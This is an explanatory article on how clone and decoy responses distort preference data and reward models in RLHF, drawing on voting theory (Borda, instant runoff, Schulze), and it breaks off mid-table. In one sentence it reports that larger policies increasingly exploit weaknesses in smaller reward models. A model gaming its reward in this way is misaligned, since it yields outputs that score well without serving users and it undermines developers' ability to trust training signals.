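# Decoy and Clone Effects in Preference Data for Model Training

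## How preference labels become a reward

Clone and decoy effects occur when the set of responses being compared, rather than people's preferences, changes what a language model learns. Developers train most chat models partly on judgements of which of several responses to a prompt is better. If many of those responses are near-copies of one answer (clones), or one is plainly a worse version of another (a decoy), the trained model may favour a different kind of answer even though the judges' preferences have not changed. Voting theorists and consumer psychologists knew of these effects decades before anyone trained a language model this way, and much of the theory comes from them.

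### From prompt to trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text, and after that stage it tends to reproduce whatever its training documents contained, including harmful material. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual remedy, and still the dominant one according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

1. One or more models write a number of responses to a prompt. Together these make up the candidate pool.
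2. An annotator, a person who states which response is better, sees some of them side by side. The set on view is the slate. A slate of two is a pair, the typical format.
3. The annotator picks the better response, and the developers store the choice as a label: this prompt, this response preferred, that one not.
4. From many thousands of labels the developers fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a score.
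5. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores. In this role researchers call it the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

Training uses a reward model because labels are scarce. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats training as a kind of voting, points out that the model's scores have to generalise to responses nobody compared, prompts nobody tried and people nobody asked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the labels. It makes the same assumption about how scores produce choices, so most of what follows applies to it too.

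### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores counts. Scores of 2 and 1 give the better response a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. With no gap the chance is 50%; a gap of 2 makes it 88%.

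Fitting runs the formula backwards. For a label in which the annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

and the developers look for the scores that make the sum over all labels as small as possible. At a gap of 1, a label that agrees with the scores costs 0.31 and a label that goes against them costs 1.31. If 73 annotators out of 100 chose the first response, a gap much wider than 1 would save a little on each of the 73 and lose more on the other 27, so the fit settles at about 1.

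A rate of 73% can arise in different ways, though. Every annotator might waver, choosing the first response about three times in four, or 73 out of 100 annotators might firmly prefer the first response and the other 27 just as firmly prefer the second. The labels look the same in both cases, and the fit treats the variation as noise around one shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward both measures preferences and combines conflicting votes. The rule for combining them is in the loss function, where few people think to look for it.

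### What the policy does with the scores

A policy trained on scores alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so the classical recipe adds a brake. For each prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. If the policy is free to take any shape, the best one has a closed form:

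$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

In words: take each response's old probability, multiply it by the exponential of its scaled score, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the push towards high scores. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight of the brake, which is the reciprocal.)

Because of that exponential, small errors in the scores can have a large effect on what the trained policy writes. Suppose annotators like two responses equally well and the base model writes them equally often, but their fitted scores differ by 0.2. The reward model then predicts that annotators prefer the overrated response 55% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. When the trained policy writes one of the two, it writes the overrated one 55% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, 88% with $\beta$ at 10, and over 99% with $\beta$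 at 30. An error that would hardly show up in a test of the reward model can therefore determine which response users see.

The formula describes an ideal policy that real training does not reach, because training stops early and a network cannot set the probability of every response separately. Some developers also omit the KL term, and without it the ideal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however small its lead. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, describes dropping the term from the reinforcement learning stage as common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability from doing so. The scores at that stage came from answer checkers and a language model's ratings, so the result has no direct bearing on rewards fitted to pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies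 increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller than the policy.

### Who supplies the labels now

People still supply many preference labels. The French government runs a public website where visitors compare language models' answers, and it had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). HelpSteer3, a dataset used in several recent projects, holds 40,000 pairs of responses. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), its labels run from –3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), so they record how strongly a response is preferred as well as which one.

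In NVIDIA's recent models, however, a language model acting as a judge, rather than a person, compares the responses that the policy writes during training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained this judge on HelpSteer3, part of the public votes from the Arena comparison site, and some newer human preferences. It used the judge throughout its main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate RLHF stage near the end. Human labels therefore affect the policy indirectly, through the judge. Judges in this family read two responses, reason about them, and give each a score along with a ranking. NVIDIA prefers them to traditional Bradley–Terry reward models because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), recent work shows that they generalise better. Such a judge need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so theorems about the formula apply to it only by analogy.

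The Olmo 3 team made most of the preference pairs for the chat version of its model without human annotators. For one part of the data, it took a large model's response as the preferred one and a tiny model's response as the rejected one. For another part, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs in each part. Early versions of the judged part brought no gain over the team's older data, probably because nearly all the models in the pool were good and the pairs had little contrast. The team then included responses from weaker models in every judged set and used the worst response in each set as the rejected one, which helped. The developers therefore tuned the make-up of the pool, using benchmark results as a guide.

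It is harder to determine how much of the training depends on preferences. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA describes how the Super model learns from several specialist teachers. NVIDIA trained the chat teacher mainly by RLHF, using some newly collected preference data. This teacher accounted for 20% of the prompts in one round and 30% in the next. Most of the other prompts went to teachers for agentic tasks, reasoning and vision. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also describes an RLHF stage, but it used an existing open reward model and no newly collected labels. Any distortion in the labels behind that reward model would have come with it. For the closed models that most people use, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and notes that they disclose little about the process.

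### Clones and decoys in a pool of responses

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) used the prompt "Describe Paris" in an experiment. Suppose there are two responses to this prompt. The museum response describes five museums and what hangs in each, in two hundred words. The café response describes two cafés in sixty words and is a pleasure to read. Sensible people will differ over which is better, because the museum response is more informative but takes longer to read.

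A *clone* is a response that every annotator values the same as another, for instance the museum response with one comma moved. (Voting theory uses the word more loosely, for a candidate that every voter ranks next to another, even if the voter likes one of them slightly more.) An *approximate clone* is very close to another response in content and in how annotators value it, such as the museum response with "famous" in place of "celebrated". Procaccia and colleagues suggest measuring closeness of content as the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. They assume that an annotator's valuation changes only gradually with that distance, so texts with nearby embeddings are also close in value.

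A *decoy* is an option that is clearly worse than one response, the target, but not clearly worse than another, the competitor. In the example, a third response could also spend two hundred words on museums but name only three and leave out what hangs in them. It is as long as the museum response and less informative, so hardly anyone would choose it over the museum response. It is not clearly worse than the café response, because it is more informative but slower to read. This thin museum response is a decoy, with the museum response as its target and the café response as its competitor.

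Duplicate-detection software could easily mistake the worse of the two museum texts for a clone of the other. The texts share a subject and perhaps half their sentences, and their embeddings may be close together, but every annotator can see that one is worse. Cases like this make it harder to assume that texts with similar embeddings have nearly equal value.

### Distortion in the fit and distortion in the label

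Clones do their damage when labels are aggregated into scores. The fitted scores can shift even if every label is honest and would have been the same whatever other responses were in the pool. Each response gets a single score, which has to account for all the comparisons it takes part in. Under ideal conditions, the fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average rate at which people prefer a response to the others in the pool. If most of the pool is museum responses, a response's Borda score mostly reflects how often people prefer it to museum responses. This matters when people disagree. If all annotators shared one set of scores and chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the clones would do no harm given enough labels, because the same score gaps would explain every comparison.

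Procaccia and colleagues produced the effect in a simulation. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward fitted to the original pairs gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added approximate clones to the dataset, art scored highest. They built this example to show the problem, using one prompt and simulated annotators. They draw no conclusion about how often it happens in practice.

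The same dependence can arise when a model judges responses during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a judge to compare every pair of responses that the policy sampled for a prompt. A response's reward therefore depends on the other responses, and many near-copies among them should be able to change it. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA instead compared each response with one fixed response from another company's model, so near-copies in the batch do not affect the comparison. The set-up suggests that this change would protect against clones, though NVIDIA does not present it as a defence against them.

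Decoys change the judgement itself. Someone who sees only the museum and café responses might pick the café. If the thin museum response is also shown, the same person might pick the fuller museum response because it is clearly better than the thin one. The decoy has then changed the label before any fitting starts, and a better loss function cannot by itself recover the choice the person would have made without it. The standard choice models exclude this effect by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available.

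A decoy effect requires the annotator to see the third option or remember it from a recent comparison. An isolated pair largely rules this out, because it can show the museum response with either its competitor, the café response, or its decoy, the thin version, but not both. The effect can still carry over when one annotator labels several pairs for the same prompt in a row and remembers the thin version from an earlier pair. Clone effects don't require the annotator to see or remember a third option, as in the Paris dataset, which consisted entirely of pairs.

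However, annotators may have seen more than two responses at once even when the data is stored as pairs. Developers often have people rank a larger slate and then convert the ranking into pairwise labels, as Halpern and colleagues note. A ranking of four responses yields six such labels, and each may be influenced by the two responses it leaves out. Unless the developers also store the slate, nobody can tell afterwards which labels came from annotators who saw only two responses.

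## Where near-duplicate responses come from and how common they are

Clones distort a reward only if the candidate pool contains them. The usual ways of building a pool produce many responses that look alike, but it is much harder to tell how many are strict clones, meaning that each annotator values them equally. Researchers have mostly measured how similar the texts or ideas are, which is easier but only roughly indicates whether responses are clones.

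### How a pool fills with look-alikes

The simplest source of near-duplicates is repeated sampling from one model. A developer sends the same prompt several times, and the responses differ because the model picks each word partly at random, but most are versions of the same few answers. Suppose a model gives some version of the museum response to "Describe Paris" 80% of the time and some version of the café response 20% of the time. Then 64% of random pairs contain two museum responses, 4% contain two café responses, and only 32% contain one of each. In a pool of eight, all eight will be museum responses about one time in six. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer depends as much on the sampling and filtering as on what people prefer.

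Preference training should make the concentration worse. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.2 in fitted scores turned an even split between two responses into 88 to 12 when $\beta$ was 10. If those two responses represent two kinds of answer, and developers draw the next pool from the trained policy, the share of pairs with the same kind of answer on both sides rises from 50% to 79%. This calculation assumes an ideal policy, but developers do draw pools this way. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes sampling two responses per prompt from the current policy and using a small ranking model to choose between them.

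One way to try to reduce near-duplicates is to sample from several models. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 pairs, started with four responses per prompt from different models. GPT-4 scored them, and the commonly used version pairs the top response with one of the other three at random. How much this helps depends on how differently the models answer, and the measurements below suggest the benefit is limited.

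Developers may also add paraphrases on purpose, so that the reward model learns to ignore wording. They take a labelled pair, have a language model rewrite both responses, and copy the original label onto the new pairs. With three versions of the museum response and three of the café response, one human judgement becomes nine pairs. If every response gets the same number of paraphrases, the proportions in the data don't change. They shift if a quality filter removes more paraphrases of one kind of response than of another. This can happen with long factual responses, which give the paraphrasing model more chances to introduce a mistake.

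Another common method is to draw a larger batch, score every response automatically, and pair the best with the worst. This is meant to produce pairs that differ clearly, and it tends to do so when the batch contains several kinds of answer. But if the batch is eight versions of one answer, the top and bottom scores mostly reflect scoring errors. For eight equally good responses with normally distributed errors, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 2.8 standard deviations of the error, compared with 1.1 for a batch of two. The pair can therefore pass a filter that requires a clear margin, even though neither response is better.

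Finally, duplicates arise when developers merge datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets and found that TuluDPO, the largest, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Anyone who combines the two without checking for overlap counts the shared pairs and their labels twice.

### How alike the responses are

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They turned every response into an embedding and computed the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

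Within a single model, the 50 responses to a question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With a much higher temperature (the setting for randomness) and min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in a description of iPhone cases.

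Jiang and colleagues did not test the causes. The earlier studies they cite point to alignment training, training on synthetic text, and training data with too little variety.

Two responses can have a similarity of 0.8 without being near-duplicates, because even quite different answers to one question share a topic, a length and a tone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested this with responses from 43 of the original models. They grouped the responses to each question by idea, once with a clustering algorithm and once with a language model that read the texts, then measured the similarity of pairs with different ideas. The median was 0.72 with the clustering algorithm and 0.70 with the language model, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

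So the low end of the range between models is about what responses with different ideas would produce. Jiang's same-question pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But 0.8 is a poor threshold for identifying clones, because a developer who merged everything above it would sometimes merge a comparison of time to a river with a comparison of time to a thief.

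Counting ideas directly is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, so two responses drawn at random would both contain a river about 65% of the time. In the older responses from Jiang's team, a river appeared in 90.2%, and more than a hundred other images appeared less often.

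Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, so the pool was still lopsided, though less so than for time. Responses that share an idea can still differ in ways annotators would notice, since one river metaphor can be fresh and another tired, so the 48% figure does not mean that about half the pool are clones.

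Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same questions are. Human answers may be repetitive too; people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The objection matters for the claim that language models narrow human expression, but much less here, because the fit depends on the mix of responses in the pool, whether or not people would have written the same mix.

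Comparing responses by their embeddings or ideas leaves out what annotators value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses that differed in values. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one response might offer the support of faith and another the reassurance that healing takes time. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values, which put physical and economic security above personal autonomy.

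Four such responses may differ in wording and detail, but they are close to clones for an annotator who cares mostly about whether the response respects her faith. Changing the temperature did not reliably help. Mixing models didn't solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues used the responses of 21 models in PRISM, a dataset known for its variety, standard training methods still had trouble learning the missing preferences. The models could write the missing kinds of response when a prompt asked for a varied set, so the gap comes from what they write by default.

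### Duplicate rates in public datasets

There is little evidence about the datasets that developers train on. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, computed the similarity between the preferred and rejected response in four public datasets. HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, contained many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, which is consistent with HH-RLHF's responses coming from one family of models and UltraFeedback's from many. Shen's team used a different embedding model from Jiang's team, so the two sets of similarity scores are not directly comparable.

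Exact copies seem to be a minor problem, at least in UltraFeedback. *InSPO* (2025) describes removing exact duplicates, responses of unsuitable length, unsafe examples and pairs with a low margin. Together, the four filters cut the dataset from about 64,000 pairs to about 60,000, so exact duplicates made up at most about 6%. However, the duplicate filter catches repeated records, not pairs whose two responses differ by a comma.

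Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of their five datasets, the preferred response got the higher score only 70–80% of the time. In HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, the score differences clustered around zero, which they attributed to near-identical responses. Pairs like the museum and café responses would also produce that pattern, since they are nothing alike but might well receive equal scores.

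There is no good estimate of how many near-duplicates are in the response pools behind preference datasets. Many public datasets keep only the responses that ended up in a pair, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the pool, and developers of closed models disclose even less. An estimate would also need many annotators per pair, to distinguish pairs of responses that people value equally from pairs they disagree about. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, but they did so to study disagreement rather than to count clones.

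### What a forced choice between near-duplicates adds

When two responses about a museum differ by a few words and an annotator has to choose between them, the choice still becomes a label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 means annotators choose the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. The rate would be the same if 95% of annotators chose at random and the other 5% all preferred that response.

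Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for how many judgements it takes to detect a preference. If $\delta$ is the distance between the true rate and 50%, a standard test at the 5% level needs about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgements to find the preference nine times out of ten. Applied to score gaps, the rule gives these numbers:

| Score gap | Preference for the better response | Judgements needed |
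|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 4,200 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | about 1,060 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | about 175 |
| 1 | 73.1% | about 49 |

Jiang and colleagues mention that existing datasets typically have three annotators per item. Three labels on a single near-duplicate pair provide almost no evidence about which response is better.

Lee also looked at how often models are closely matched on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site now called Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgements, 17.6% had a win rate between 40% and 60%. On a similar site for code, 41% did. These figures describe models over many prompts, so they only indirectly indicate how many pairs of responses are near-ties. Two models can tie overall even if each clearly wins on half the prompts.

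When Shen and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in their four datasets, reward models trained on the data still kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The main change was that their predictions moved towards 50%. The researchers also compared training on dissimilar pairs with training on a random sample of the same size. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, often did better on the dissimilar pairs, while models with a billion parameters or more showed little difference. This suggests that near-duplicates mostly waste labelling effort. It is weaker evidence about clone effects, because the researchers tested accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, with the same mix of responses.

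A small but consistent bias is a bigger worry than random errors because it does not cancel out over thousands of pairs. Suppose annotators tend to favour longer responses, as if length added 0.3 to the score, and the better response is the shorter one. If it is better by 2, the bias lowers its win rate from 88% to 85%. If it is better by only 0.1, it wins 45% of the time, so most labels favour the worse response. Length will then help a reward model predict the labels on near-duplicates.

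Sometimes the developers introduce the bias themselves. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) describes a rule that treats the longer response as better when a pair in UltraFeedback has tied scores. In a code dataset, Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in which the two programs did the same thing and the preferred one merely had more commentary.

Model judges can strongly prefer one response over another with the same content. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took 200 answers to factual questions and made a copy of each that added only source labels and similar decoration. GPT-5.5 preferred the decorated copy 85.8% of the time, although it could have declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Length alone did not explain the effect. The pairs were artificial, but a training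 set of such pairs labelled by a judge with this bias would consistently favour citations without reflecting any difference in quality.

Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and judges tracked average human ratings less well when the responses were of similar quality. Part of that drop is expected, because any correlation shrinks when the quantity being predicted hardly varies. Still, a reward model will often assign different scores to responses that people like equally.

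Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce several votes on a pair to the majority label before fitting a model. A 13 to 12 split then gets the same label as a 25 to 0 vote, so near-ties can't be identified during fitting.

### Training with ties

Annotators and judges can report a tie if the interface lets them, but developers often discard these reports. Shen and colleagues removed ties from the Arena data before training, and Lee also left them out of his analysis, since they don't help show which model is better. For training a reward model, though, a tie is useful evidence that two responses should get the same score.

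One way to use it, known as tie training, is to put the pair into the dataset twice, once with each response as the winner, or to choose the winner at random. The loss function stays the same. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the pair of opposite labels costs

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\log(1+e^{m})$$

which is smallest at $m=0$. It comes to 1.39 there and 1.63 at a gap of 1. So the fit pulls the two scores together, and any feature that separates the responses loses influence. If one museum response has citations and the other doesn't, and annotators find them equally good, the reward model learns to give no credit for the citations alone. A forced choice decided by the citations would have had the opposite effect.

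The evidence for tie training comes from proofs for models that are linear in a fixed set of features and from experiments on small networks. The largest network was a language model with a billion parameters that chose between invented hotels. Tie training made it rely less on irrelevant details such as the street number, even though the added pairs were near-ties rather than exact ties. Nobody seems to have tested tie training on the near-duplicates in a real candidate pool.

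It also depends on recognising ties correctly. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which both responses reached the right answer but one left out a step in the evidence. Two annotators agreed the fuller response was better in 91 pairs. As the researchers gave the judges stricter instructions to ignore presentation, the judges stopped rewarding citations but began to call many of these pairs ties. A response with a missing step closely resembles the decoy, the thin museum response. Training on these pairs as ties would teach the reward model not to penalise omissions.

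### Deliberate duplication

If the contents of the pool affect the result, someone who supplies responses could gain by submitting many similar ones. The documented case comes from a leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private model variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that developers with this kind of access could publish their best result and withhold the rest. The platform replied that it invites every developer to submit models for testing, and that it isn't treating anyone unfairly if one developer chooses to submit more than another.

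Most of the advantage in that case comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, which is not a clone effect. But Arena votes also end up in training data, including that of NVIDIA's judge. A developer who enters two dozen variants of one model supplies more of the responses people compare there, and if the variants write alike, the resulting data contains more near-duplicates. Whether this has changed any reward model is unknown.

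## Clones in voting theory

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) sets out an exact condition that a voting rule must meet to prevent anyone from gaining by adding similar candidates. The paper opens with a story from the economist Nicolaus Tideman's childhood. At twelve, he stood for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

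### The criterion

Suppose every voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. A set of clones $C$ is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or level with one. For every voter $i$, any two clones $x$ and $y$, and any outsider $z$,

$$x \succ_i z \iff y \succ_i z$$

Voters may disagree about the order within the group and about where the group belongs in the ranking. A rule is independent of clones if deleting any one clone from every ballot respects both of these conditions:

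- One of the clones wins before the deletion if and only if one of the remaining clones wins after it.
- A candidate outside the set wins before the deletion if and only if the same candidate wins after it.

So adding a clone must not change whether a member of its group wins the election. The criterion allows any of the clones to be that winner, whereas a stricter condition, composition consistency, also determines which clone wins.

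### Vote splitting and its opposite

Under plurality voting, each person votes for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose all of Michelle's supporters ranked Charlotte second and all of Charlotte's ranked Michelle second, which makes the two girls clones. Michelle would then have beaten Tideman 23 to 13 if Charlotte had not run. Because both girls ran, they split those 23 votes and Tideman won.

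The same thing seems to have happened in 1969, when two Canadian cities merged and residents voted on a name. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), opinion polls showed that a majority preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also offered "Lakehead". Thunder Bay won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for Lakehead and 8,377 for The Lakehead. Together, the two similar names received about 60% of the vote. Referendums are especially prone to this problem because anyone can write a dozen near-identical proposals, whereas near-identical politicians are harder to find. Near-identical responses are even easier to produce with a language model.

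Under the Borda rule, clones help each other instead. Each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it on a ballot. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. With only those two candidates, A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add B′, which everyone ranks just below B. First place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0:

| Candidate | Three voters: A, B, B′ | Two voters: B, B′, A | Total |
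|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Adding B′, a clone of B, makes B the Borda winner, although three of the five voters still prefer A to B. B gains a point on all five ballots for beating B′, while A gains one only on the ballots of its three supporters. In reward fitting, Borda scores appear as average win rates, which here are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for B′. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) calls plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive".

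B′ also fits the description of a decoy, because everyone thinks it is worse than B but two of the five prefer it to A. Adding it raises the Borda score of its target, B, without changing anyone's preference between A and B. A rise in the target's Borda score after adding a decoy therefore does not by itself show that the decoy influenced people's judgement.

The result depends on voters consistently preferring B to B′. If they liked the two equally, each would beat the other half the time, and B's average win rate would be 45%, below A's 60%. Adding more equal copies would move B's average closer to 50% but never above it.

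When there are more kinds of candidate, a clone can also change which of two other candidates wins. In one of Tideman's examples, 48 voters rank five candidates and the Borda rule elects *y*. If *w* withdraws, *x* wins instead, even though *w*'s only clone is *v*. Both *v* and *w* beat *x* by 18 votes and lose to *y* by 14, so when both run, the Borda rule counts *x*'s 18-vote loss and *y*'s 14-vote win twice.

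### Rules that pass

Tideman examined thirteen rules and found only two that were independent of clones. One declares a tie whenever the majority preferences at the top form a cycle, so it often fails to pick a winner. The other is instant runoff, which he calls the alternative vote. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, this rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers each of those ballots to the next candidate listed on it.

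When instant runoff eliminates a clone, the next surviving name on each of its ballots is another clone, as long as one remains. The votes therefore stay within the set until a single clone is left, and that clone holds the same ballots it would have held if the other clones had not run. In the class election, Charlotte would have been eliminated first and her 11 votes would have passed to Michelle.

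Other rules that repeatedly eliminate candidates can still fail clone independence. Eliminating the candidate with the most last places fails the criterion, and so does eliminating candidates with below-average Borda scores. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among elimination rules that assign points to each ranking position, only instant runoff satisfies a version of clone independence.

Instant runoff, however, can eliminate a candidate who would beat every rival head to head (a Condorcet winner), and moving a candidate up on a ballot can make that candidate lose. Tideman therefore devised Ranked Pairs, which avoids both faults. It sorts all head-to-head results by margin, then accepts them one by one from the largest down, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the resulting ranking wins. Clones have identical margins against every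 outsider, so the procedure keeps them together in the ranking unless ties interfere.

Ties can make the ranked pairs rule sensitive to clones. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, found an election with seven candidates and nine voters in which removing a clone changed the set of possible winners. They repaired the rule by using one voter's ranking to break ties, but *Split Cycle* (2020) points out that the repaired rule no longer treats all voters alike.

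The Schulze method also starts from head-to-head results, but it compares candidates through paths, which are chains of victories. Suppose *a* beats *b* by 20 votes to 10 and *b* beats *c* by 18 to 12. These victories form a path from *a* to *c* with a strength of 18, the strength of its weakest link. One candidate ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back.

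To see why clones make no difference, replace a candidate *d* with several clones of *d*:

1. Every old path through *d* has an equally strong copy through any one of the clones, because each clone has the same results against outsiders as *d* had. No strongest path gets weaker.
2. Take any new path between two outsiders that passes through the clones. Cut out everything from the first clone to the last and put *d* in the gap. Every link that remains was already in the path, with the same number of votes, so the shortened path is at least as strong. It also existed before the clones arrived, so no strongest path gets stronger.

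The strengths between outsiders are therefore unchanged. The same argument applies to paths that start or end at a clone, so one of the clones wins exactly when *d* would have won.

Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze cannot simply replace reward fitting. Instant runoff needs each voter's full ranking, while Ranked Pairs and Schulze need only the majority result for every pair in the pool. All three pick winners and do not score responses that nobody has compared. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the independence of clones criterion to reward fitting by requiring that adding a near-duplicate response barely change the fitted reward.

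Tideman considered and rejected a more obvious remedy, which is to identify clones first, hold a contest among them, and let only the winner advance. A tiny change in the ballots can determine whether two candidates count as clones, which changes the procedure and may abruptly change the outcome. Removing duplicates above a fixed similarity threshold has the same weakness.

### Approximate clones

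In an election with thousands of voters, a single odd ballot is enough to stop two candidates from being clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, asked whether the good rules remain safe when two candidates are merely close to being clones, and measured closeness in two ways:

- $\alpha$ is the share of voters who rank at least one other candidate between the two.
- $\beta$ is the number of candidates ranked between them, averaged over all voters.

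Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero for perfect clones, but they can differ widely otherwise. Suppose nine out of ten voters rank two candidates next to each other, and the tenth ranks one first and the other last out of a hundred. Then $\alpha$ is only 0.1, but $\beta$ is 9.8. If instead four of the ten voters rank a single candidate between the two, and the rest rank none between them, both measures are 0.4.

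The natural extension of the criterion would require that if either member of a close pair withdraws, the outcome stays the same, except that the other member wins if the withdrawn candidate had been the winner. No rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can guarantee this, however close the pair is. Suppose 50 voters rank three candidates *a, b, c*, 50 rank them *c, b, a*, and one ranks them *a, c, b*. Then *b* and *c* are perfect clones, and only one voter in 101 separates *a* from *b*. If *a* wins and then withdraws, *b* should win, but *c* beats *b* 51 to 50. If *b* or *c* wins and then withdraws, the other should win, but *a* beats each of them 51 to 50.

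*The Schulze Method of Voting* gives an example in which adding a near-clone changes that method's winner. Thirty voters rank four candidates, and *a* wins. When a fifth candidate, *e*, joins, the winner changes to *b*, although no voter changes the order of the original four. Every voter ranks *e* below *d*, and 28 of the 30 rank *e* directly below *d*. The other two rank *b* between *d* and *e*, so *b* beats *d* by 17 votes to 13 but beats *e* by 19 to 11. Before *e* joined, the strongest path from *b* to *a* ran through *d* and had a strength of 17, less than the 18 votes *a* gets against *b* directly. The new path through *e* has a strength of 19.

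Delemazure also tried a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two close candidates can withdraw without changing whether the pair wins or which outsider does. The Schulze example meets it, since removing *d* instead of *e* leaves *b* the winner. But with four or more candidates, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze can all violate even this version, at any value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ above zero. Here is the counterexample for instant runoff, with 45 voters:

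| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | a, b, c, d |
| 10 | b, a, c, d |
| 10 | d, a, b, c |
| 11 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

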